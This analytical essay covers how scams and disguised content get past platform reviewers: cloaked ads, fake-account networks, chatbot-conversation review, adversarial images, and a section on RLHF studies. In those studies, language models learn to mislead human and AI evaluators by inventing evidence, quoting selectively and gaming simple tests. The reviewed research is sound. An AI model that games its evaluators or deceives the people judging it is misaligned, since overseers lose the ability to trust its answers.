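Outsiders can test ad review by submitting ads that break the rules and seeing what gets through. In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz created ads that asked people if they wanted a 10% weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He placed them through three resellers with access to the protected agency accounts, and told each reseller that he did not intend to follow Meta's rules. The first ads went live within 20 minutes. Over a week the ads appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 people, and more than three dozen of those people got in touch.

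Horwitz's test shows that such ads can run, but he doesn't report how many were submitted and approved, so there is no approval rate. In an earlier trial without an agency account, he confirmed that Meta's systems often shut down flagged ads immediately. The ads in his later test apparently ran because of the agency accounts rather than any disguise.

Other tests do have counts, though from small samples. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness sent Facebook eight ads containing explicit hate speech against the Rohingya, a persecuted minority from Myanmar, and Facebook approved all eight. In 2024 it sent three platforms eight ads containing false claims about the US election. TikTok approved four and Facebook approved one. YouTube approved four but asked for proof of identity before it would publish any.

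Eight ads is a small sample. A platform that approved 70% of such ads would still approve all eight about 6% of the time. The researchers also picked the ads themselves, so the results don't describe ads in general. None of these ads hid its meaning from a human reader. A platform that approves openly rule-breaking ads probably won't do better with cloaked ones, but a platform that rejects the open ones may still miss the cloaked ones. The 20-minute approvals also suggest that software made most of these decisions, so the tests are weak evidence of how well people review ads.

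### Visiting the page as a user would

Cloaking depends on telling checkers apart from users, so the direct countermeasure is to make the check look like a user's visit. A platform can open the link from different places and devices and compare the results. Meta says it uses AI to detect cloaking.

Repeated visits help only if they fail independently. If each visit has a one-in-five chance of getting the fraudulent page, ten independent visits will find it with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But if the site recognises something that all ten visits share, they will all get the innocent page. Such shared mistakes are called correlated errors, and they matter for human reviewers too. Comparing visits also produces false alarms, since an honest shop may show different prices in Paris and Manila.

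Victims have seen the page shown to users without having to imitate one, so a screenshot from someone who clicked the ad may be better evidence than anything the reviewer can get by clicking it again, if the screenshot reaches the reviewer. The reviewer training that the European Commission asks for should help with crude scam ads but do little about cloaked pages, because reviewers can't judge a page they aren't shown.

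### Checking again after approval

Repeat checks deal with pages that change over time. If a platform checks every T hours and a page turns bad at a random moment, the bad version runs for T/2 hours on average before the next check. Horwitz's ads reached almost 3,000 people a day. With daily checks, a scam with that reach would run for 12 hours on average and be seen by about 1,400 people. Hourly checks would cut this to about 60 people but would require 24 times as many checks. These estimates assume that the check finds the real page. If a page is cloaked and the checks always come from the same recognisable place, checking every hour will keep producing the same wrong verdict.

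It also matters which ads a platform rechecks. Meta learned that Japanese regulators were searching the Ad Library, its public database of ads, to judge how well the company controlled scams. According to Reuters, staff worked out the most common search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Eventually, they went four days without finding any. Meta later made its systems recheck every ad that came up in a new search.

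Stone said this wasn't misleading, because deleting an ad from the library also removes it from the platform. That is true of the deleted ads, but the searches stopped being a fair sample. Ads that regulators were likely to look for got an extra check that other ads didn't, so regulators saw a cleaner selection than users did.

### Verifying who is paying

Advertiser verification means checking the identity of whoever places an ad. It works even when the page is perfectly cloaked, because it doesn't depend on seeing the page. It also stops banned advertisers from signing up again with a new name and birthdate.

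The best evidence comes from Taiwan, which required platforms to verify all advertisers and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's analysts found that unverified advertisers there had produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29% in the markets that required it. Taiwan's digital ministry reports that investment scam ads fell by 96% over a year, but Taiwan also introduced its own AI scanning and a public reporting portal, so the fall can't be attributed to verification alone.

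Part of the reduction came from ads shifting to other countries. Meta found that when it blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often elsewhere. A national rule can therefore protect one country's users at the expense of another's, and Meta staff concluded that verification would have to be global to reduce scams overall.

Meta estimated that verifying advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that it could lose up to 4.8% of its revenue from advertisers it would have to block. It decided against global verification but has since moved towards it. Meta (2026) aims for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70% in March, and for the rest to come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. Because the target is a share of revenue rather than of advertisers, many small accounts could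 remain unverified. Ten per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue would be about $16 billion.

A verified name can also be false or borrowed. Propellerfish found that fraudsters use AI to fake documents in case Meta asks for them, and Meta sent legal warnings to eight former business partners over services that included renting out trusted accounts. Large advertisers may not be trustworthy either. Beijing Tengze Technology was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers, and Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke the rules on deceptive practices. Reuters found that the address of the company's registered headquarters did not exist.

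## What if every item is harmless and the harm lies in the pattern?

Advertiser verification checks the account behind an ad instead of the ad itself. For some kinds of abuse, checking the account is the only option, because no single item breaks a rule.

Suppose a private clinic opens in a small town, and its owner uses fifty accounts to leave one comment each under the local newspaper's post about it. One comment is about how kind the nurses were to the commenter's mother, and another is about being glad to find parking. Fifty reviewers each get one comment and clear it, and each verdict is right, since a real patient could have written any of them. But the platform's records show that all fifty accounts signed up in the same week, the comments arrived about forty seconds apart, and one phone had logged in to every account.

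Together, the comments mislead readers about how many people are speaking, but no single comment contains evidence of that. More knowledge would therefore not have helped these reviewers, though it might with coded language, and neither would second or third opinions.

### Half a million accounts with nothing to report

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a much larger case. Meta removed more than 500,000 Facebook accounts and Pages that were finding targets for gift-card fraud, mostly in the United States. The accounts posted AI-generated pictures, celebrity material and emotional religious or political posts in large public groups. The scammers told people who reacted to a post that they had won a giveaway, then moved the conversation off Facebook, asked for personal details and demanded a fee to release the prize.

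Meta doesn't report how reviewers judged individual posts from this network, but it writes that such bait "looks indistinguishable from ordinary posts", so a reviewer would have had good reason to clear one. Few of the posts may have reached reviewers through user reports, because people tended to take them for generic clutter rather than a scam.

Two things gave the network away. The captions contained coded strings, which Meta believes the operators used to track their campaigns, much as legitimate marketers do. A small number of devices also connected to a disproportionately large number of accounts. The accounts appeared to come from many countries, but Meta traced the core of the network to people in Nigeria. The strings were in plain view in the captions, so a reviewer could have seen one. In a single post it would have looked like a typing error or a stray product code, and it became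 evidence only when it turned up across many accounts. (The size of the network doesn't tell us how much harm it did, since Meta gives no number of victims.)

A network run from Israel worked much like the clinic's fifty comments. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, four Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and believes the operators worked for several paying clients. Their main accounts posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists. Clusters of automated accounts used AI to write comments that fitted each post, to make the main accounts look popular. About 248,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram, although some of them may also have been fake.

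Even the content can be genuine. A Russian state-linked organisation, ANO Dialog, promoted real Reuters and Politico articles to Americans. The articles were about a Russian presidential representative, and the organisation surveyed Americans at the same time to measure what they thought of him. A reviewer who checked one of those articles would have found ordinary journalism.

Some networks have hardly any posts to review. Meta disabled more than 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced mainly in Pakistan. It thinks somebody was storing them for later use in scams. Many had computer-generated Hindi names that no Hindi speaker would use, and their registration details also set them apart.

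### How platforms find the links

A platform can look for abuse in how a single account behaves, such as how often and when it posts, or in the links between accounts. The usual way to picture these links is a graph, in which each account is a point and a line joins any two that share something unusual, such as a device. Fifty accounts make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. In the clinic example, the shared phone joins every pair. Among fifty real commenters from one town, a few pairs might share a tablet at home, but the rest would have no line between them.

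When Meta finds a network, it removes the whole network at once. According to Meta's *Security*, this makes it harder for the operators to come back than removing accounts piecemeal would.

The first lead often comes from outside the platform, as in these two cases, where each company had only part of the evidence. Meta found a network of over 2,000 accounts, mostly from Ghana and Nigeria, by following email addresses that an American centre for elder fraud had linked to scams. The accounts mostly used Facebook and Instagram to prepare for fraud that was meant to happen elsewhere. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a tip from WhatsApp.

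AI is making repeated text a less useful clue for finding fake accounts. These accounts used to post the same text, so software could group the copies, but a language model can easily write fifty different comments. Every influence network in Meta's August report used generative AI in some form. The same concern came up in workshops with 43 online safety specialists, described in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites a day in 2023 when a single viral meme produced a million reports to the American clearinghouse for child abuse material. Staff could cope only because software grouped the copies, and a million different images would be harder to group.

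Meta believes that behaviour and technical traces still expose networks however good their AI-written content is. It points out that it identified the networks in its report through such signals, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds because a network that left no such signals would not be in the report. Small networks may also be harder to find. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes one with four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts, some of them posing as everyday Americans. Thirty-five accounts leave far fewer traces than half a million, and if the operators keep them technically separate, almost nothing may link them.

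### What the results measure, and who gets hurt by mistake

Published figures on fake accounts mostly count removals. In a report under the EU's code of practice on disinformation, Meta says it acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Over the same period, its estimate of the fake share of daily active users rose from about 4% to about 5%. Since that share rose even as removals grew by more than half, removal counts don't measure success, and may mostly reflect how many fake accounts people tried to create.

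None of these figures measures how often network removals are mistaken. Investigators who study a network for weeks probably make fewer mistakes than Meta does across all its enforcement on Facebook, where about 9% of actions are mistakes. But losing an account is worse than losing a post, and if just 1% of the 500,000 accounts and Pages in the gift-card case had belonged to real users, 5,000 of the removals would have been mistakes.

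Genuine groups that act together are most at risk of being mistaken for fake networks, because they share many of the same signals. Suppose a platform examines 100,000 clusters of accounts, of which 100 are fake networks. Sixty of the fake clusters post in sudden bursts, and so do about 1,000 (1%) of the genuine ones. If the platform acted on bursts alone, it would punish about 17 genuine groups for every fake one.

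Adding a second signal helps less when the two signals tend to occur together in genuine groups. For example, half of those 60 fake clusters might also share devices, while only one in 1,000 genuine clusters overall does. If the two signals were unrelated in genuine groups, 30 fake clusters and one genuine one would show both. But people who post in a burst are often in the same room, like volunteers who share laptops in a campaign office. If a tenth of the genuine groups that post in bursts also share devices, 30 fake clusters and 100 genuine ones would show both signals. These numbers are invented, but any platform that tests its signals one at a time and then multiplies the results faces this problem.

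Meta's rule on influence operations gives these volunteers some protection. It applies to accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people about who they are, whatever they post. A union branch whose members post the same message under their own names doesn't break the rule. Dissidents who coordinate under invented names are much closer to breaking it, and to outsiders they can look a lot like their imitators. One Iranian network aimed at Nigeria, South Africa and other African countries posed as nurses, researchers and women's rights advocates, and posted in local activist groups. The real members of those groups were then unknowingly linked to fake accounts.

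A person wrongly caught up in such a removal will find it hard to appeal, because there may be no post to defend. The Oversight Board has dealt mainly with individual posts, but Meta says the Board has now agreed, for the first time, to review the company's approach to disabling accounts.

### How a conversation with a chatbot reaches a person

Companies that run AI chatbots have a similar problem with private conversations. There is usually no other user to report them, so the companies depend on software to pick out the few that a person should read.

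OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company detects and handles misuse. Automated systems, including classifiers and lists of blocked terms, scan what users write and how they behave. When these systems flag an account or a conversation, trained staff review it along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke a rule, or pass the case on for closer review. OpenAI bans users for serious violations, and users can appeal. A small number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria for risk. If staff find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police.

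These reviewers get more context than most social media reviewers, who may see only a single post. OpenAI says it provides this context because "a single message may seem harmless on its own" while a longer pattern suggests something worse. The reviewers still see only what the user typed and what the chatbot answered. They don't know whether the user owns a weapon or is writing a novel unless the user mentions it, and then they have to decide whether to believe it.

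A request that looks like ordinary work is especially hard to judge on its own. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covers accounts that OpenAI banned for cybercrime, whose users had posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. Real law firms write to clients, and real dating agencies write friendly messages to strangers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to try to make their messages more engaging and less obviously foreign, which is the same help that millions of people who work in a second language ask for.

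Meta found a user of its chatbot polishing fake security alerts, who asked it to remove the emojis so that the text looked more professional. Taken alone, that request is harmless. Meta also allows educational and defensive requests about computer security, because the people who protect systems need many of the same tools as attackers. It may act when a user is particularly persistent, which a reviewer can only judge from more than one request.

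This probably affects what gets flagged. Over about a month, nearly 92% of the prompts that Meta's software flagged for possible cyber misuse involved developing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. Fewer than 5% involved techniques for deceiving people. Meta notes that this reverses the usual pattern, in which deception is the most common way into a system, and takes it as a sign that most of these users were at an early stage. Another explanation is that requests for exploit code are easier to recognize, since a request for a deceptive email can look like a request for an ordinary one. Meta also warns that its observations depend on where and how it looks.

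### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then five children and a teacher at a school. The attacker then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister to explain how the company had handled the account. The automated system detected the account and sent it to human review. The reviewers found that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI closed the account. But they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral to the police at the time.

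About a dozen employees debated what to do about the messages, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Some thought the messages pointed to real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it.

The software flagged the account, the reviewers saw that something was wrong, and OpenAI acted on it, so this was not a miss in the usual sense. But the staff could not settle whether the user meant it. A reviewer can often tell from the text whether it breaks a rule, but whether the user will soon attack someone depends on the user's life, and the text is only one piece of evidence about that.

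The word "imminent" made a referral even less likely. The attack came seven or eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who was sure of the danger might have found it hard to call it imminent in June. The ban also ended the record that later reviewers might have learned from, and it did not keep the attacker away from ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered the attacker's second account only after police released the attacker's name. If the two accounts had been linked, reviewers would have had a longer history to judge, though we can't tell whether it would have changed their minds.

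OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with hard cases. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the same account today. That is plausible, but we can't learn much from it because everyone now knows what the user went on to do. Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, asked when the criteria had changed and got no answer.

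Since then, all the pressure has been to report more. The minister asked OpenAI to reconsider whether the police should see each message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. In September, British Columbia and the local school board sued Altman and OpenAI. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, points out that no court has ever held an AI company to a duty to warn the police, and that every claim in the suit is untested.

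### The price of reading everything

Wider review would catch some people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but it would also expose the conversations of many more people who are no danger to anyone. Noor Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that users were angry to learn that OpenAI scans conversations and may report them to the police. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. If they expect a stranger to read their conversations, some who most need help with violent thoughts may stop mentioning those thoughts, and reviewers would lose that information too.

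OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests or which countries were involved, so outsiders can't tell how often it was right. By comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first six months of the year.

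A referral can lead to someone's detention while their guilt is still in dispute, as it did in one case OpenAI cites as a success. Rijo relays a report that the authorities in Brazil accuse a 36-year-old farmer of discussing, over two months of conversations with ChatGPT, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved the boy's life. The man's lawyer denies the accusation and says that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators had less context for judging his messages than OpenAI's own reviewers had.

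How much a review intrudes on users' privacy depends a good deal on how it is organised. Suppose software flags 10,000 users with 300 conversations each, and 200 of those users are dangerous. If staff read every history in full, they read 3 million conversations, 2.94 million of them from users who pose no danger. If they first read the five conversations around each flag, and then read the rest only for the 1,000 users they still have doubts about, they read 345,000 conversations, about a ninth as many.

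OpenAI's process works roughly this way, since it reserves deeper investigation for a small number of cases. This reduces the work but also lowers recall, because a reviewer who sees five conversations will dismiss a user whose intentions show only across months of separate, ordinary-looking messages.

Finding networks of accounts can be less intrusive, because software can compare devices and posting times without anyone reading private messages. But it also reveals who works with whom, which may put a protest movement or a union under a hostile government in more danger than anything its members wrote.

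Outsiders also need some access to check how a company uses these powers, and companies can resist giving it. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting. The company is contesting the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

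## Can material be optimised to mislead human judgement?

The disguises described so far work because the reviewer lacks information, such as what the slang means, what the real web page looks like or what many accounts are doing together. In principle, someone could also mislead a reviewer who has all of this information, by having a computer search for the version of a picture or text that people are most likely to misjudge. Such searches reliably fool image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Whether they also fool people depends on whether the material is a picture or text.

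### What an adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, calculated to make a classifier mislabel it. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of a vase of flowers that a classifier confidently labels a cat after the change, although a person still sees a vase. Each pixel has colour values between 0 and 255, and changing each value by at most 2 can be enough to cause the error.

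Software calculates the change, even though the result looks like random speckle. A classifier gives each category a probability, and the software can work out how each pixel affects the probability of "cat". It then shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises that probability. Each shift has almost no effect alone, but the effects add up across many thousands of pixels.

Calculating the perturbation requires access to the classifier's internals, and nobody has that kind of access to a brain. But a perturbation calculated for one classifier often fools others too, so it might also fool people.

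### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues calculated perturbations that fooled ten classifiers at once, after blurring the images roughly as the eye does. They showed the perturbed images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashing patterns that cut off further visual processing. The viewers then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32, enough for people to notice the speckle.

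Any speckle might make a briefly shown image harder to recognise, so the researchers also showed images with the same perturbation flipped upside down. The flipped perturbation had almost no effect on the classifiers, and people made more mistakes with the upright one. In another test, neither of the labels people could choose was correct. For instance, an aeroplane altered towards "dog" appeared in a session about cats and dogs. People picked the targeted label more often than chance would predict.

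*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in an experiment with the same design and number of people, the upright perturbation raised the error rate by between 4 and 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down one. The effect is real, but people saw the pictures for less than a tenth of a second. Elsayed and colleagues chose perturbations that would generally not mislead a viewer with unlimited time.

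### Pictures shown for as long as people like

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit. In three experiments, with 389, 396 and 389 people, two nearly identical versions of a picture stayed on the screen until the participant chose one. For example, participants might see two versions of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and be asked which looked more like a cat. They typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily.

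Participants chose the answer the classifiers would have given slightly more often than chance. Across alterations of 2 to 16 levels, the difference was about 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. With the smallest alteration, people in the omelette-style experiment chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that had played no part in making the images chose it 85.3% of the time.

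People made few errors when asked what a single altered picture showed, even at 16 levels. The closest result to an ordinary mistake comes from an untimed test with cats and dogs at 32 levels, where the error rate was 13.5%, against 8.9% for the control images. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of this difference may be due to speckle covering useful parts of the picture.

Other studies have found mixed results. *Representation of White- and Black-Box Adversarial Examples* (2019), a brain-imaging study, found no effect on people's category judgements. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people often misclassify altered pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of images that are only 32 pixels wide and so contain little detail.

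*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments with 1,800 people in total. Viewers saw images that had fooled classifiers and were mostly asked to guess the machine's answer. In the first experiment, they chose the machine's label over a random one 74% of the time. Guessing how a machine went wrong is different from making the same error, so this result is not evidence of a much larger effect on human judgement, though it may look like one. Zhou and Firestone compare the images to clouds that look like dogs, which nobody mistakes for real dogs.

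Even the 74% may depend on the choice of images and labels. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that agreement between people and classifiers dropped to near chance once they controlled for these choices. They think people had mostly made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

### Stronger effects from robust classifiers

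Engineers can make a classifier harder to fool by training it on altered images with the correct labels. Small speckle no longer changes the answers of this "robust classifier", and the alterations that do fool it tend to make more sense to people.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust classifiers to alter photographs, then showed them for 200 milliseconds to 119 people, who chose among nine kinds of animal. At the largest alteration in the main range, about 90% of answers did not name the original animal. When the researchers altered a photograph to look like a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size from an ordinary classifier had hardly any effect. The disruption was similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds,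 so the short viewing time was not the main cause.

These alterations were small only in a technical sense. A dog picture that still looks like a bird after a long look has arguably become a picture of a bird. The altered photograph was almost a quarter as far from the original as two unrelated photographs usually are from each other. By my arithmetic, the largest alterations moved a typical pixel value by about 20 levels. In the three experiments where Veerabadran and colleagues showed pairs of pictures, no value moved by more than 16, and in the subtlest pairs none moved by more than 2.

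The same technique can help people judge images correctly. *L-WISE* (2024) used a robust classifier to choose and enhance training images for beginners learning to tell categories apart. The beginners learned faster and did better on ordinary images afterwards.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tried to create images that different people would interpret differently. They generated handwritten digits that fell between two numbers, such as 3 and 7, and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. A classifier adjusted to one person predicted that person's answers about 5 percentage points better than a classifier adjusted to the whole group. The researchers then used pairs of these individual classifiers to generate digits that two people read differently more often than a random baseline.

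The newest experiment suggests that robust classifiers are still a poor substitute for a human viewer. For *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, published in November, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' answers without a time limit. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time on the images made to target it (48.6% to 51.3%). The majority choice among the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

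The four scores had to average 50%, because the two classifiers always disagreed and each human answer matched exactly one of them. The experiment could still have found one classifier that was much closer to people than the rest, but it didn't. A comparison with 17 other robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the images, is more informative. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues didn't try to shift anyone's perception, so their result doesn't contradict the 2023 one, but it does mean that an image can completely fool a robust classifier without affecting people.

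### Would an altered picture get past a reviewer?

A reviewer usually has seconds rather than milliseconds and can look again, so the untimed experiments are the better guide in this respect. They found shifts of a few percentage points when people had no good reason to prefer either answer. If the smallest shift, 2 points, carried over unchanged to 1,000 posts that reviewers were equally likely to clear or reject, they would clear about 520 instead of 500. For posts that reviewers recognise at once, the difference would probably be close to zero. A 2-point advantage could add up for someone who uploads a million advertisements, but it is no use to a seller with only one.

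Reviewers also judge meaning, which these experiments didn't test. Making a photograph slightly more cat-like doesn't change what its caption offers for sale. In the Knin cartoon, reviewers could presumably see the rats, but they also had to judge whom the rats stood for.

Disguised content also has to make reviewers and buyers understand the same post differently. An alteration strong enough to make a reviewer see a bird instead of a weapon will make buyers see a bird too. Wei and colleagues came closest to producing such a difference, but they used ambiguous digits and hundreds of answers from each person. A seller doesn't know which reviewer will get the post, and the useful difference between reviewers and buyers is in what they know rather than in their eyesight.

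Small perturbations are therefore mainly a threat to automated filters. As with algospeak, the software may miss a violation that a person would see plainly, provided the post reaches a person at all. They are also fragile. Zhou and Firestone note that slightly rotating or resizing an image with this kind of very fine speckle usually restores the classifier's original answer, and platforms routinely resize uploads.

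Visible changes in presentation may matter more to reviewers. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) used software to repeatedly edit photographs of products, houses, job candidates and hotels, keeping the edits that an AI judge preferred. The edits changed features such as lighting and background but not the main subject. They shifted the choices of nine AI models and significantly shifted those of 154 people. This experiment is closer to ad review than the ones with speckled animals, because a reviewer deciding whether a shop looks genuine is partly judging presentation. But choosing a hotel is very different from deciding whether a post breaks a rule, and better lighting doesn't change whether a product is banned.

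### Text trained on people's approval

The concern with text is that a language model could learn which wording gets approval, whether or not the content deserves it. Text has no equivalent of invisible speckle in images, since readers can see every word.

Developers already routinely train models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the model until its answers score well. If raters can't spot a certain kind of error, answers containing it score as well as correct ones, and may score better if the error makes them sound more confident or complete.

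Simply selecting among a model's answers can make misleading ones much more common without making the model any more dishonest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which studies why models agree with users' false beliefs, analyses a procedure in which a model drafts several answers and returns the one with the highest predicted rating. Suppose one draft in twenty is wrong in a way that raters like better than any correct answer. With a single draft, users get such an answer 5% of the time. With sixteen drafts, they get one about 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶), because a draft of this kind wins whenever there is at least one.

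*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on people. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten engineering students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

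RLHF made people more likely to accept the models' wrong answers, though it barely changed how often the models were right. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For wrong programs, the students' acceptance rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. The equivalent error in moderation would be failing to catch harmful content.

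The trained model made up evidence for its wrong answers or quoted selectively. The programs became harder to read and passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to run. The readers had the evidence in front of them, but the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 4,000 words, which hardly anyone can read carefully in three minutes.

### Was the training realistic?

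Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The program that predicted ratings was never given the story. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and learned to make its answers sound right instead.

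They repaired one of the three training set-ups, using a newer model that could take in whole stories. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they restored the cuts and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern didn't return. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. They think the underlying risk is plausible but the published effects are probably inflated.

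This makes the 2024 result weak evidence about how well-run companies train chatbots, but I think it is still useful for moderation, partly because of the flaw. A program that rates an argument without the story is much like a reviewer who judges a post without its thread. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. If the judge can't check the facts, training on the judge's approval will tend to reward whatever looks convincing.

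Later work supports the general mechanism but provides less evidence about people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test with a marketplace setting, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements also became more common.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was trained using an AI evaluator's answers to questions about the model's solutions. Its accuracy improved at first but collapsed after much longer training, while its reward kept rising, because the model had found ways to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. Providing the true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Because the evaluator was an AI, this doesn't show how easily people would be misled in the same way. It does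 suggest that a judge who seems reliable early in training can become unreliable later, even if the judge hasn't changed.

Someone optimising posts to mislead reviewers would get much poorer feedback than these researchers did. A reviewer may have approved a post that stays up, but more likely no reviewer saw it. The platform may also close the poster's account after removing posts. The poster could test posts on an AI system instead, and the hotel and product photographs show that edits chosen by an AI judge can also influence people. But the robust-classifier results show how far an AI system's judgements can differ from a human viewer's.

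In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who co-authored both the 2018 and 2023 perception experiments, fears that AI will generate video, audio and text optimised for one particular person, based on that person's online history. Platforms don't normally reveal who will review a post, which gives reviewers some protection from such targeting that ordinary users lack.

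### What nobody in these experiments tested

None of these experiments used professional moderators. The participants were mostly online volunteers, students and freelancers who sorted animals and digits, compared photographs, or checked answers and programs. None of them applied a platform's policy to harmful posts, so we can't use the figures to estimate how many more harmful posts moderators would miss if the posts were optimised to mislead them. Moderators know the rules and have seen many tricks, which should help them, but they also work faster than Wen and colleagues' evaluators and under conditions that a later section describes.

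A useful test would mix posts optimised against reviewers' verdicts and posts disguised by hand into an ordinary moderation queue, then compare the results. It would also have to show the posts to their intended audience, because otherwise a post that nobody understood would count as successfully disguised.

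## How often do reviewers miss violations, and how would anyone know?

We can't tell how many extra misses a disguise causes without knowing how often reviewers miss ordinary violations. Platforms publish many figures about moderation, but most describe software or removals. Some of the best direct evidence on decisions to clear an item comes from a side check in a Google paper on a different topic.

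### A second look at 500 comments

Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, studied whether LLMs could help reviewers (a later section covers their trial on a live queue). They used 50,000 English comments that Google's reviewers had already judged, finding violations of four policies in 40,000 and clearing the other 10,000. To check these verdicts, the researchers drew 100 comments from each of five groups (one for each policy, plus the cleared comments). Two researchers labelled every comment independently, using Google's public policies, and a third helped settle disagreements. They could also mark a comment as impossible to judge without its context.

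| Reviewers' verdict | Researchers disagreed | Needed context | Researchers agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No violation | 8% | 15% | 77% |
| Election misinformation | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| Harassment | 2% | 7% | 91% |
| Violent extremism | 0% | 4% | 96% |
| Hate speech | 2% | 8% | 90% |

The researchers rarely disagreed when a comment had been marked as a violation, but they thought 8% of the cleared comments broke a rule, and they couldn't judge another 15%. One of the comments they couldn't judge urged somebody to shoot a horse, which could be a threat or advice about a video game.

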